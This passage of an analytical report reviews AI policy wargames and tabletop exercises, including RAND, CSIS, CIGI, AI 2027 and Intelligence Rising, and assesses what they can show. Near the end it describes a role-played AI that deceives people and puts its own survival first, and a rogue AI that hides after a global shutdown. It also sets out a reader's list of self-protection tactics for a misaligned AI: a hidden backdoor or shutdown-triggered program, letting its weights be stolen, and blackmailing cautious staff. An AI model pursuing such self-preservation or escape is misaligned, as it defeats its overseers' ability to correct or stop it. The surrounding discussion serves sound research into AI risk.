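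Intelligence Rising includes some of this friction, since its American president can be at odds with a company. But four teams with two actions each can't show a Treasury secretary objecting to the economic cost of a shutdown that the defence secretary wants. RAND's format can, at least in principle. But the published reports mostly describe disagreements between views and rarely connect them with the departments that players represented, so it is hard to tell whether the friction came from the players' roles or from the players themselves.

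### A Canadian exercise in the same season

Canada tried a different approach at about the same time, with a full-day workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes their discussions.

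The organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties about 2030: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the front. Five possible rates of progress, two levels of control and three numbers of actors make 30 combinations. They chose five:

1. AI Stall, in which AI stays near its 2025 level but becomes more controllable.
2. Precarious Precipice, in which controllable AI is close to AGI and society depends on it heavily.
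3. Hypercompetition, in which two or more actors control superintelligent systems.
4. Hyperpower, in which only one does.
5. Rogue ASI, in which nobody controls the superintelligence. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

They favoured extreme cases because governments tend to neglect such cases. They included controllable superintelligence, which they consider highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would mean governments should have plans.

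RAND's players decide how to respond to one crisis that same day, while the Canadian participants considered what to do over the coming years in five possible futures, so their recommendations differ. The Canadian report proposes arms control among the leading AI powers, checks to prevent any one person or group from capturing powerful AI, and a ban on developing superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. It also suggests that the powers agree on protocols that make sabotage and retaliation predictable, so that neither leads to unexpected escalation. In Cyber Surprise, the players who wanted to sabotage LING MAO had no such protocol to follow.

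Canada's position probably matters as well. A country without a leading AI project gains little from a race and has good reason to prefer international rules. The Canadian report advises such countries to lay the groundwork for an agreement that the leading powers could join later. In Two Moonshots, the players represented a country that could win the race, and they disagreed about whether to seek an understanding with China.

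The Canadian findings are harder to trace to the participants. The executive summary combines the workshop's discussions with background literature, and the description of the scenarios comes from a paper that the organisers sent out beforehand. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text doesn't necessarily represent their views. It is therefore hard to tell how much of its recommendation for international cooperation came from the exercise with 30 officials and experts and how much came from the paper they were sent.

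### What the design can't show

The Infinite Potential exercises are tabletop exercises rather than wargames in the strict sense. Participants usually play one government, China appears only in briefings, and the organisers write both turns in advance. If a group recommends sabotaging LING MAO, no Chinese player decides whether to retaliate, and the next briefing stays the same. Players' willingness to escalate is therefore evidence of their first reactions, but weak evidence of how far they would go against an opponent who responded. RAND has separate games for relations between states, such as the one in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025).

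Some versions include other countries as players. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games that RAND ran in Europe or with European scenarios. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed these with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They show that the format can be used outside the United States, but each committee still responds to its crisis without another country's committee in play. Running German and American cabinets in separate rooms, each waiting for the other's decision, would test the allied coordination that players keep asking for.

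In every scenario, something has already gone badly wrong. RAND designed the exercises this way because it expects AGI policy to develop through crises, so they can't test that expectation. They also can't show how often such crises will occur, and they are poorly suited to slow problems in which no single meeting matters much. A committee that meets because 26 people are dead will also tend to want action. Some of the funding for this work comes from philanthropists who worry about catastrophic AI risk, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. RAND states that its donors have no influence over findings, and any bias is more likely to be in the choice of subjects than in the notes of any session.

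Notetakers look for issues, capabilities and playbooks, so each report ends up listing things the government lacks. Players can add to the list without giving anything up. In Robot Insurgency they asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, secure communications, rapid AI analysis, ways to attack a rogue agent, a back channel to Beijing and more. A real budget would force them to choose, which would show more clearly what they thought mattered. Viral Uplift is more useful here because its players named a top priority.

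Smith and colleagues report few counts. They sometimes give the number of sessions in which a subject came up, such as two for public messaging and one for compromised communications, but elsewhere they write of "many participants", and they don't list what each group finally recommended to the president. They pool the four sessions, so a reader can't compare the group made up entirely of officials with the one made up mostly of junior analysts. Even if all four groups did the same thing, one could say with 95% confidence only that more than about 47% of similar groups would do it, and that assumes the four were a random sample, which they weren't. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between sessions.

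Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs of Robot Insurgency could let players attribute the attack quickly, or give them a finished playbook to criticise. The first four runs established that players would like fast attribution, but not whether having it would change what a committee recommends. RAND could test this by randomly assigning similar groups to play with or without it.

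## Strategy games between the United States and China

In RAND's simulated White House meetings, players who recommend sabotaging a Chinese system never learn how China responds. Games about the rivalry between the two countries must also account for China's response. RAND has designed two such games, Tsunami and Breakwater. In July 2026, members of Congress took part in an exercise in which an AI agent played China.

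### What changes when the other side can answer

A committee that plays alone has to guess the consequences of an attack. When another team plays the rival, that team determines many of the consequences by retaliating, giving way or doing something the first team hadn't thought of. Threats and promises also start to matter, because the rival team has to decide whether to believe them.

The other team may also misread a move. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation that he helped organise. The American team believed it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing to fight. The article is about relations between the two countries in general, but AI would create many opportunities for the same mistake. If Washington asked its leading lab to pause model releases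 for six months for safety testing and to tighten security in the meantime, analysts in Beijing would see the same signs they would expect from a secret sprint to AGI. A facilitator who knew what the Americans intended and wrote China's response alone could easily overlook this.

The quality of the Chinese team's responses depends on who is on the team. If its players are American, the responses are American guesses about how Beijing would react, though they at least come from people assigned to disagree.

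### Tsunami

In October 2025, RAND published its account of Tsunami, a game that explores how AGI could change relations between states while countries are developing it and after they start using it. The national leaders in the game have to develop AGI and fit it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems.

Intelligence Rising largely leaves out the stage of putting radically transformative AI to use, because a team that builds it safely has won. In Tsunami, a government that builds AGI must still put it to use, and the time this takes affects how tempting it is to attack a country that is about to succeed. If AGI brought dominance overnight, a rival would have to strike before the breakthrough or not at all. If the leader needed three years to re-equip its factories and armed forces, the rival could spend that time copying the technology or bargaining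 for access to it. An attack might also still work during those years, so slow adoption makes a panicked strike less likely but leaves more time for a deliberate one.

RAND draws lessons from Tsunami about how nations might behave as they develop and deploy AGI, and about how to design games and apply them to policy. The design lessons need much less evidence, since a designer can learn in one afternoon that players misunderstood a rule or ran out of time. Learning how nations behave from the same session requires assuming that the players reasoned as national leaders would. RAND says the game provides insights into leaders' decision-making, which is a strong claim when other people play the leaders. Its stated aim, to "begin illuminating" the dynamics, is easier to accept. That aim makes Tsunami closest to what Bartels calls a system exploration game, which draws out what players believe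 about a problem.

### Why a state might attack first

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, and a pre-emptive one when it thinks the rival is about to attack. Mazarr writes that a government might consider a preventive attack on a rival nearing superintelligence because it fears economic, technological and military subjugation, or because it fears that superintelligence, once unleashed, would threaten everyone. He notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

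These fears should lead to different behaviour after the attack. A government that fears subjugation would use the delay to get ahead, while one that fears the technology would have no reason to rush its own project and might offer to stop if the rival did too. Organisers can learn something about a team's motive by watching what it does with its own AI programme on the next turn.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to stabilise AI competition through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an arrangement modelled on nuclear deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. If the threat works, no state makes such a bid and no sabotage takes place. In Root's model, discussed earlier, both countries end up carrying out sabotage. A game in which both sides can sabotage each other could help to show which account is closer to how people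 behave. It would favour Hendrycks and colleagues if teams slowed down and rarely attacked, and Root if they attacked one another turn after turn and kept racing. The deterrence proposal also needs both teams to agree on what counts as an aggressive bid, and Swaine's simulation suggests that they may not.

### How timing changes the decision

A hypothetical example shows why a leader's beliefs about timing matter. US intelligence agencies estimate a 50% chance that a Chinese project is about to produce AGI. Washington expects a loss of 100 if the project succeeds. An attack has a 60% chance of stopping it, but brings an expected loss of 20 from retaliation and the risk of war. Attacking now would therefore prevent an expected loss of 30 and cause one of 20, for a net gain of 10.

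The president could instead wait a month, learn whether the project is real, and attack only if it is. If an attack would still have a 50% chance of working then, waiting is worth 15 (0.5 × (50 − 20)), so the president should wait. If China is moving its computers underground and the chance will fall to 30%, waiting is worth only 5, and the president should attack now. The break-even point is 40%. The president thinks Chinese AGI is equally likely and equally dangerous in both cases, which differ only in how fast the opportunity is closing.

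Even if China is moving the computers only to protect them, the move makes an attack more likely until it is finished, much as China's software repairs did in RAND's Cyber Surprise.

Fear of being hit first has a similar effect. In the earlier case where waiting is worth 15, the president might also believe there is a 30% chance that China will strike during that month, causing a further loss of 20 that an American attack would prevent. Waiting is then worth only 9, and attacking is again the better choice. The Chinese leader can reason the same way about the United States. Strategists call this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it can lead to war between two governments that would both rather wait.

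The president also becomes less willing to wait as the stakes rise. With a loss of 100 and a slowly closing opportunity, the president waits. Once the expected loss passes 200, attacking now is better, even though waiting a month would lower the chance of success only from 60% to 50%. The newsletter Import AI describes a similar problem in its discussion of another RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. If the race makes war more likely mainly when people believe in powerful AI, then teaching policymakers how powerful AI could become may add to the danger. The newsletter leaves open whether leaders should be told anyway, as most people would say they should.

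The exercises share this problem, since one aim of Intelligence Rising is to make transformative AI feel more plausible to its players. Ignorance is also risky, because a government that first learns about AGI during a crisis has less time to think. But organisers who convince officials that the stakes are enormous should probably spend as much time on the harm an attack would cause and how little it might delay AI development.

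In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. If so, faster development could make the world more stable by shortening that period.

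Her argument depends on how much the extra speed raises the danger in each year. If each ambiguous year carries a 5% chance of a preventive attack, the total chance is 40% over ten years and 19% over four. But if the faster race raises the yearly chance to 12%, because each side has less time to check what the other is doing, the total over four years is also 40%. A game could examine this by giving some groups ten years to reach AGI and others four, with the same technologies on the way.

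### Breakwater

RAND designed Breakwater to study preventive attack directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) describes the worry behind it, that the United States or China might attack parts of the other's AI ecosystem to secure its own lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. Such an attack could involve military force, cyber warfare or other means outside normal peacetime statecraft, and it could start an armed conflict and escalate catastrophically.

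The game has three research questions:

1. Under what conditions might competitors attack to slow a rival's progress?
2. How do beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect strategy and willingness to take risks?
3. What makes the competition more or less stable as it unfolds?

Answers to the first two questions would show how real players judge quantities that the example above assumes: how likely the rival's project is to succeed, how fast the opportunity is closing and how much retaliation would hurt. Players may not weigh these consistently. Someone might accept that attacking has higher expected losses than waiting and still order the attack because doing nothing feels worse. A calculation of expected losses would not predict that choice.

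RAND rightly calls its findings from the early plays "initial observations and hypotheses". The questions are about conditions, so answering them would take what Bartels calls an alternative conditions game. Suppose that teams attack in 60% of games when AGI seems a year away and in 20% when it seems five years away. Even with a difference that large, RAND would need about 23 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Those 46 games would be more than the Intelligence Rising team ran in almost four years. RAND can still learn from a handful of plays what reasons players gave for attacking.

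The subject of the game may also influence the results. A game about preventive attack has to allow such attacks, and players who know the subject will probably think of them sooner than a real cabinet that also has to deal with budgets and elections. The share of games with an attack would therefore be a poor estimate of the real danger, even after hundreds of plays. Differences between conditions are more trustworthy because all the groups get the same hint.

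Beliefs about timing need particular care. If organisers tell players that China will have AGI in a year, that belief is built into the game, whereas players who have to judge for themselves from conflicting intelligence reports are partly responsible for their beliefs and any mistakes in them.

### Members of Congress against an AI Beijing

On July 21, 2026, members of two US House committees, the Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on Strategic Competition with the Chinese Communist Party, played an exercise at CSIS about a crisis in the summer of 2027. An AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. CSIS, which organised the exercise, describes it in *Red Kraken*, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on it the next day in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. *США испугались китайского интеллекта* ("The US takes fright at Chinese intelligence"),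 in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, doesn't name the think tank but describes the same committees, AI opponent and crisis. It adds that several American technology companies helped build the agent and that Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, led the lawmakers.

In the scenario, the Chinese military holds its largest exercise yet around Taiwan and in effect quarantines the island. American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need to send forces. Beijing wants to delay those forces and put domestic political pressure on the president. A bipartisan group of lawmakers played Washington. CSIS trained Red Kraken on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

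Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports, railways and airports, and five belonged to the AI systems that increasingly help to run them. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The game had three moves:

| Move | American team | Red Kraken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread its defences across traditional and AI targets | Concentrated on West Coast ports |
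| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed | Attacked ports again, and the commercial services that connect shippers, carriers and the government |
| 3 | Kept defending a broad range of targets | Attacked undefended AI software that plans shipments |

The first move disrupted ports for about three to five days, while rail and air traffic continued. CSIS argues that even this short disruption could matter, because military cargo must pass through a few terminals and senior officials would spend those days working out whether China was sending a signal or starting a war. By the third move, Red Kraken had shifted from stopping transport to corrupting the information that planners rely on. CSIS concludes that Beijing could combine these methods to slow an American deployment while leaving its intentions unclear.

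The rules explain much of this. Game theorists call such contests Colonel Blotto games, after a fictional officer who must divide his troops among several battlefields. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the attacker sees the defences before choosing, which fits CSIS's description of Red Kraken responding to each American move. If the defenders put three tokens on every target, the attacker needs six to win one and can win five. No other arrangement saves more targets, because the five weakest never hold more than 15 tokens in total, so the attacker's 30 are always enough to win them all. Putting ten tokens on each of the three most important targets would save those three but lose the other seven.

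The American team was therefore bound to lose something and had to decide what. It defended broadly on the first and third moves, perhaps because politicians would have to explain to a port or airport why they had left it undefended. Games with other groups of lawmakers could test that guess. Red Kraken's interest in undefended software is weaker evidence about China, because any competent player would target the weakest defences.

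CSIS says the exercise demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. It notes that the attack on the ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, and that another of Red Kraken's moves had a precedent in Chinese espionage. But the agent had learned from documented Chinese operations, so the resemblance is unsurprising. A better check would be to ask China specialists to predict Beijing's moves without seeing the agent's, or to test the agent on operations that CSIS had kept out of its training. The documented record also leaves out operations that nobody discovered, and it includes none from a war between the two countries.

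The scenario also assumed conclusions that some players drew from it. According to Kommersant, one purpose was to study the consequences if China developed models as capable as Mythos, an American model from Anthropic that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. McCaul said afterwards that China was no longer months behind and was closing the gap quickly, and that the United States should secure a decisive advantage in the AI race because the risks of falling behind were too great. The exercise could explore what a capable Chinese AI might do to American ports, but it isn't evidence that China has such an AI or will have one by 2027. McCaul also reported that participants thought both Taiwan and the United States were badly prepared. The game gives somewhat better evidence for this, though its token rules guaranteed some damage.

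CSIS recommends that Congress test the relevant parts of bills against an AI opponent while drafting them. This could reveal, for instance, that a law protects port operators but not the software companies they depend on. Lawmakers would need several different opponents, since a bill may work against one agent under one set of rules only because of that agent's habits.

### What moved players towards or away from striking first

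In the House exercise, China attacked first because the organisers wrote a crisis in which it was preparing to attack. CSIS describes an agent that chose where to attack but doesn't mention whether it could have chosen not to. The American moves CSIS reports are all defensive. Kommersant reports that the lawmakers were asked whether moving troops would deter China or make the crisis worse, which was the closest they came to a decision about escalation. Reporters saw only the start of the session, and neither account gives the answer. Testing whether a show of force can prevent an attack would require an opponent that was free to back down.

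The strongest pressures to strike first appeared in exercises discussed earlier. Many players in Cyber Surprise feared losing the means to attack, while runner-up teams in Intelligence Rising had nothing left to protect. Slower crises and better-hidden footholds would ease the fear of losing access, but a runner-up would need a credible promise from the likely winner.

A live opponent doesn't seem to be enough to deter players from attacking. In Intelligence Rising, runner-up teams attacked human opponents who could retaliate, though usually when the game was almost over. Neither Intelligence Rising nor Cyber Surprise shows whether players would be more careful if their opponent had several turns to respond. Organisers could test this fairly easily by adding two or three turns after the first attack and telling some groups about them in advance.

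Reasons for restraint are harder to collect because a team that considers an attack and decides against it leaves no event to report. If organisers asked each team to record privately each turn whether it had considered attacking and what stopped it, they could learn whether players feared retaliation, doubted the intelligence or thought attacking was wrong. These reasons matter for policy because a government that holds back only because its intelligence is poor may attack once the intelligence improves.

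## Players' accounts of single games and the strategies they invented

Organisers can ask a team why it decided against an attack, but not about an option that nobody thought of. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy and shared the Nobel Prize in 2005, wrote that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". This is almost a point of logic, because anything on the list has already occurred to its author.

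*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), which is about building AI agents for combat simulations, words the quotation slightly differently and calls it Schelling's "Impossibility Theorem", although it is an observation rather than a formal proof. *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), a post on an economics blog, traces it to "The Role of War Games and Exercises", Schelling's essay in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*, where he was explaining why people who think about strategy should play through realistic scenarios and then discuss them. He had already defended crisis games in 1964, when, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), he, Robert Levine and William Jones circulated drafts inside RAND about the games' strengths and weaknesses. Levine republished the exchange in 1991.

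An opponent can think of moves that an analyst has missed, because the opponent has different knowledge and goals and is looking for whatever the other side has overlooked. Having more players also helps. If one person in twenty would think of a certain move, a lone analyst has a 95% chance of missing it, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of a dozen players will think of it if they think independently. The chance is lower if they have all read the same reports. A payoff matrix can't reveal missed moves, because the modeller has to list the moves before calculating anything.

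### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building new AI, which leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, only one of them disastrous for humanity, and the outcome depends on the choices of the American and Chinese governments and other powerful groups. The group's tabletop exercise starts from the same forecast, but players can reach other endings.

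Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played in a session with about a dozen people and wrote about it in June 2025 in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. Adler played the AI and sat opposite the players acting as the American president and his chief of staff. The player on his left represented everyone who works on AI safety as a single character. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated. Each half-hour round covered a few months, compared with two years in Intelligence Rising. The shorter periods give players more chances to react before the technology changes again. Another participant in an AI Futures session said it lasted more than six hours.

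AI improves at the pace that AI 2027 forecasts, so the speed of events is set in advance. Dice decide which values the AI starts with, because the AI 2027 team believes that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. In Adler's session, the roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if it had to. Because dice set the AI's values, a single session can't show how likely an AI is to turn against people, but it can show what people do when one might.

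The biggest difference from Intelligence Rising, where a dice roll at the end decides whether the system is safe, is that a player controls the AI. That player has to work out what the AI wants, whom to deceive and when to act. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Schelling's problem is most severe here because one person has to come up with moves that no person would think of. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's vague plans succeed, but the AI's success then depends on what the facilitator thinks a superintelligence could do.

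The participant who mentioned the six hours wanted the game world to respond accurately to creative strategies, but the responses depended on quick decisions by a facilitator who was short of time. The participant also thought they had learned about as much from a similar 90-minute game.

### Four moves in one game of Intelligence Rising

After one online game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator and three of the five players wrote down what they had done and why. Their accounts include four moves that went beyond racing or holding back.

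The American team spent about six years of game time on an agreement to stop most research into more powerful AI. The players called it the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where they negotiated it. The United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research. The players expected this to stop the race, until the facilitator pointed out that companies nobody was playing, such as Sony and OpenAI, would carry on.

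Tencent and Alphabet responded with the first unusual move, jointly using their soft power to press the outside companies to stop. This failed, and Alphabet's player began to worry that one of those companies would build transformative AI first.

Meanwhile China was building up cyber power and came close to the three-point lead that wins the game. One of the American players then made the second move by telling Alphabet that Washington would ignore research into autonomous cyber weapons, which the treaty banned. He wanted to deny China a win without abandoning the treaty. Alphabet went further and researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. Its player reasoned that if anyone was going to build such a system, it should be the company with the most talent and the most safety research.

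He had wanted to keep the research secret but did it openly because he hadn't understood how secret actions worked. The move surprised the facilitator, who wrote afterwards that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could hide its work.

China made the third move, attacking Alphabet's headquarters in Mountain View, California, with conventional forces and seven points of cyber power. It could present this as enforcing the agreement. Its player had been thinking only of anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator told him in a private call that other countries would condone military force. The attack cut Alphabet's talent to one point, and the company's single attempt to complete AGI failed.

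For the fourth move, the American team offered to submit unconditionally to Chinese rule, hoping to prevent a catastrophe. An election had just brought in a populist president, so the facilitator gave the offer very low odds of success, and the dice roll failed. The United States then attacked China with nuclear weapons. The facilitator's summary appears to describe the same offer as a bill in Congress to join a Chinese-led coalition for peaceful AI, and it does not mention a surrender.

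China won through its cyber power, spent years checking that its advanced AI was safe, and then deployed it successfully. This seems to conflict with the finding by Gruetzemacher and colleagues that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. One of their three facilitators ran this game online, so it is probably among the 43. They may not have counted China's delay because it had already beaten its rivals, so waiting no longer carried any risk. Even so, the game suggests that teams refuse to wait because of their rivals rather than because they don't care about safety.

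### A worldwide shutdown and a strike

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, describes another exercise based on AI 2027. It took place in Washington, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI unmistakably went rogue, and the players responded with an international shutdown, unplugging all the servers. Neither of AI 2027's two endings includes such a step.

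The players still thought they had lost. Locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end of the game, most players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else by manipulating people, hacking or using some method they would never think of. No further rounds tested this. The players were applying Schelling's argument to themselves, treating moves they couldn't list as a reason to expect defeat. Their judgment is good evidence of what informed people in that room believed about superintelligence, but it only weakly supports conclusions about what a hidden AI could do with a few computers.

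According to the post, the shutdown also switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. A group that had planned only for the decision to shut down could easily miss this drawback.

The sixth move comes from a group that adapted the AI Futures exercise for animal welfare. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 and played four rounds in three hours. Their roles included governments, AI labs, farming companies, campaigners, funders and the media. The scenario began in January 2029, with China exporting an AI-run system for raising caged chickens.

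The campaigners organised a strike by vegan employees of a leading AI company to protest the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly, but after the second round the game's organisers announced that American labs had built AGI, which made the strikers replaceable and ended their bargaining power. The US government then chose, as a move in the game, to order the company to fire them. The strike suggests that lab employees can influence how companies use AI only while the companies still need them, so a campaign that relies on them has limited time to succeed.

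### Which moves a matrix could hold

A matrix in which each country either races or holds back can represent some of these moves, but not what made them important.

| Move | Closest entry in the matrix | What the matrix leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and Alphabet press other companies to stop | Joint restraint | The other companies |
| Washington ignores a banned project | The United States races | A limited breach, and a company that exceeds its permission |
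| China attacks Alphabet | None | Force as a punishment for breaking a treaty |
| The United States offers to submit | The United States holds back alone | Giving up control as well as speed |
| All countries shut down their AI | Joint restraint | An AI that has already escaped |
| Lab employees strike | None | Employees as players |

The shutdown is the most instructive case because the matrix already includes it but gives it the wrong payoff. In the first matrix in this report, joint restraint gave each country 3 and a joint race gave each 2. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a dangerous AI has already escaped when the countries stop, and that an escape makes restraint worth nothing. Joint restraint is then worth 3 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 2 once *p* exceeds a third. Both countries would then do better racing together than stopping together, so the game would no longer be a prisoner's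 dilemma. This assumes that AIs left running would contain the escaped one and cause no new disaster, which is doubtful. If they wouldn't, the escape would lower the value of racing too.

The repeated game in Abraham and colleagues' model already includes a punishment for cheating, the threat of a permanent race. China's attack was much harsher than that threat, and it hit a company rather than the government that had failed to control the company.

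### Ideas that never came up

Players probably invent less in most games than these accounts suggest, since people are more likely to write up an exciting session than a dull one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players on government teams often struggled to come up with inventive or effective regulations, which they take as a reason for outside experts to advise governments early. Two or three people with half an hour can't do the work of a ministry, so real governments may be able to devise better regulations than the games suggest. Military and cyber moves are also easier to improvise than a licensing system, which might partly explain the violent endings.

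The facilitators noticed that teammates thought of more imaginative actions when they could argue face to face, which was hard to reproduce in video chat. They didn't measure creativity, and groups that met in person may have differed from online groups in other ways. Online games could still produce surprises, such as the attack on Mountain View. The facilitator of that game called it the most interesting one he had run since moving online.

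Players sometimes rejected surprising ideas from the organisers, which could keep those ideas from affecting play. Many resisted the scenario in which one company becomes rich enough to take control of the future. The facilitators allow that the players' view of markets might be realistic, but suggest they may have overlooked the precedent of the East India Company, which was enormously powerful in the eighteenth century.

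The AI 2027 team has had a similar experience. In one of the scenario's endings, a company committee restricts Agent-4, a misaligned AI that the company uses for research and cybersecurity. A reader asked why Agent-4 hadn't protected itself first, and suggested three ways to do it:

- It could plant a hidden way back into the company's network, or a program that would act if someone shut it down.
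- It could let a competitor steal a copy of it, and claim afterwards that defending against another AI is hard.
- It could leak embarrassing facts about employees and committee members who favoured caution.

One of AI 2027's authors conceded that these strategies were plausible and that none had come up in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He doubted that the strategies were low-risk, especially the first two, because getting caught would be disastrous for the AI. He also called the objection the best the team had received.

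A single reader had supplied what several groups of players had not, and the team only had to reply. Schelling's argument requires another person's thinking, which a critic can provide in a written comment as well as an opponent can in a game. A game adds pressure and a response, which a comment doesn't. But if a strategy would occur to one AI player in ten, there is a 35% chance that it won't appear in ten sessions, so its absence is weak evidence about whether a real AI would use it.

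### What one game can establish

A single game can show that a move is conceivable. After the Singapore Agreement, for example, a treaty drafter can check whether a real proposal covers only the companies that negotiated it.

Players sometimes had odd reasons for how they responded to a move. China's attack shocked Alphabet's player because companies controlled by the facilitator had done similar research for several turns without punishment. The American player who allowed the breach felt that he kept switching between portraying a realistic administration and playing an altruist who had infiltrated the government. By the time he realised what Alphabet was doing, he had spent his team's two actions and had about two minutes to react. He realised only later that the United States could have tried to stop Alphabet by force.

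He also noticed that, because the game had no shared victory, he shouldn't have minded who won if he cared enough about avoiding catastrophe. He ignored that thought because he didn't want to spoil a competitive game. Real presidents don't have that reason to compete, though they have others.

Some events came from haste rather than strategy. When China's player posted a revised draft of the agreement, he left out a line committing China not to hack and to give up a point of cyber power. The American player signed without noticing. The omission made it harder to accuse China of bad faith when it kept building its cyber forces, although China's player says he hadn't foreseen this. Governments have lawyers who compare drafts, so a treaty negotiator can learn very little from the episode.

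A single game can't show that a move is likely. The player who ordered the attack on Alphabet had played before, and had asked for the Chinese role because he wanted to outmanoeuvre opponents he expected to be kind and cooperative. Another player might have protested to the United Nations instead.

A single game also can't show that a move would work, because so much depends on the facilitator's quick rulings. In this game, he ruled that other countries would condone an attack on California and that the outside companies would ignore Tencent and Alphabet, and he gave the American surrender very poor odds. If he had ruled that the attack united the world against Beijing, the same move would have looked like a blunder. Organisers could easily test such rulings by describing the move to several experts after the game and asking each separately for the odds. If their answers ranged from 5% to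 70%, the move's success in the game would be almost no evidence that it would succeed in reality.

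## How results change with who plays and from run to run

The attack on Mountain View happened partly because the person playing China came intending to outmanoeuvre his opponents. If one player's temperament can change how a game ends, the results also depend on who the organisers invite and on luck.

### Who played Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the place and type of client for each of their 43 games. Twenty-one games took place in the UK, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight were fully remote. Players tended to be younger, better educated and more affluent than average.

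The organisers found most groups by word of mouth. University courses, think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, student groups and training courses account for 26 of the games, and AI companies for four. Government is not one of the named categories, though policymakers may have played in other groups.

At least 39 games included people with expert knowledge of AI development or governance, if people still training for the field are counted. People already working in the field were a majority in at least 10 of these games, and trainees were a majority in another 15. In the remaining 14, at least a couple of players were working in the field or training for it.

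Five of the 43 games took place at conferences held by the effective altruism community, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about AI risk, and some work on it full time. These five games had 20 to 60 players each, or 100 to 300 in total. If the other 38 games had the usual 8 to 12 players each, conference players made up roughly a fifth to a half of everyone who played.

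This selection could bias the results in either direction. People who already worry about AI are probably more willing to propose treaties and safety research, and the facilitators acknowledge that players' personal biases may explain why almost every game had a champion of AI safety. But a player who believes that a rival's unsafe system would kill everyone has an unusually strong reason to deploy first, while an official who had never heard that argument might see no need to hurry. No team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns, but real governments could be either more or less likely to do so.

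Players with a technical background often focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business thought more about regulation or markets. The groups played 27 of the 43 games before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16 after it. In the early games, players usually started by worrying about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. Later players knew more about AI risk and played their roles more confidently, so they spent more time on races and coordination. Because the paper pools all the games, a reader can't tell whether, for instance, attacks on the leader became more common as players learned more.

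### Westerners playing Beijing

Players of Intelligence Rising were less comfortable portraying Chinese leaders than Western ones. This makes the game vulnerable to mirror-imaging, the intelligence analysts' term for the mistake of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. Even players who felt at ease may have portrayed leaders inaccurately, since the facilitators saw no clear sign that more confident players were more accurate.

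The Chinese governments in these games tended to prioritize aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals its developers intend, so the games that China won were often also the ones with the lowest risk of an AI disaster. Real Chinese leaders may share this priority. But a player who cares about AI safety and knows little about Chinese politics could easily attribute their own concerns to the Chinese government, which would then be cautious in the game whether or not it is in reality.

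Players' stereotypes may be why the Chinese government and Tencent usually behaved as one team. A player who had worked at Tencent might have hidden research from Beijing as readily as Alphabet's players hid it from Washington. Stereotyping would make the games' China too united, in addition to the excess caution that mirror-imaging would give it, and both errors would make a Chinese victory look safer than it might be.

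In the crisis game described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), one invented country stirs up an uprising in a border region of another, where many people belong to its own ethnic group, and then claims the region. American players struggled to understand why a state would go to war over such a place if it contained no strategic asset. Many teams' plans discussed the importance of the region's port, which the organisers had mentioned only in a background booklet.

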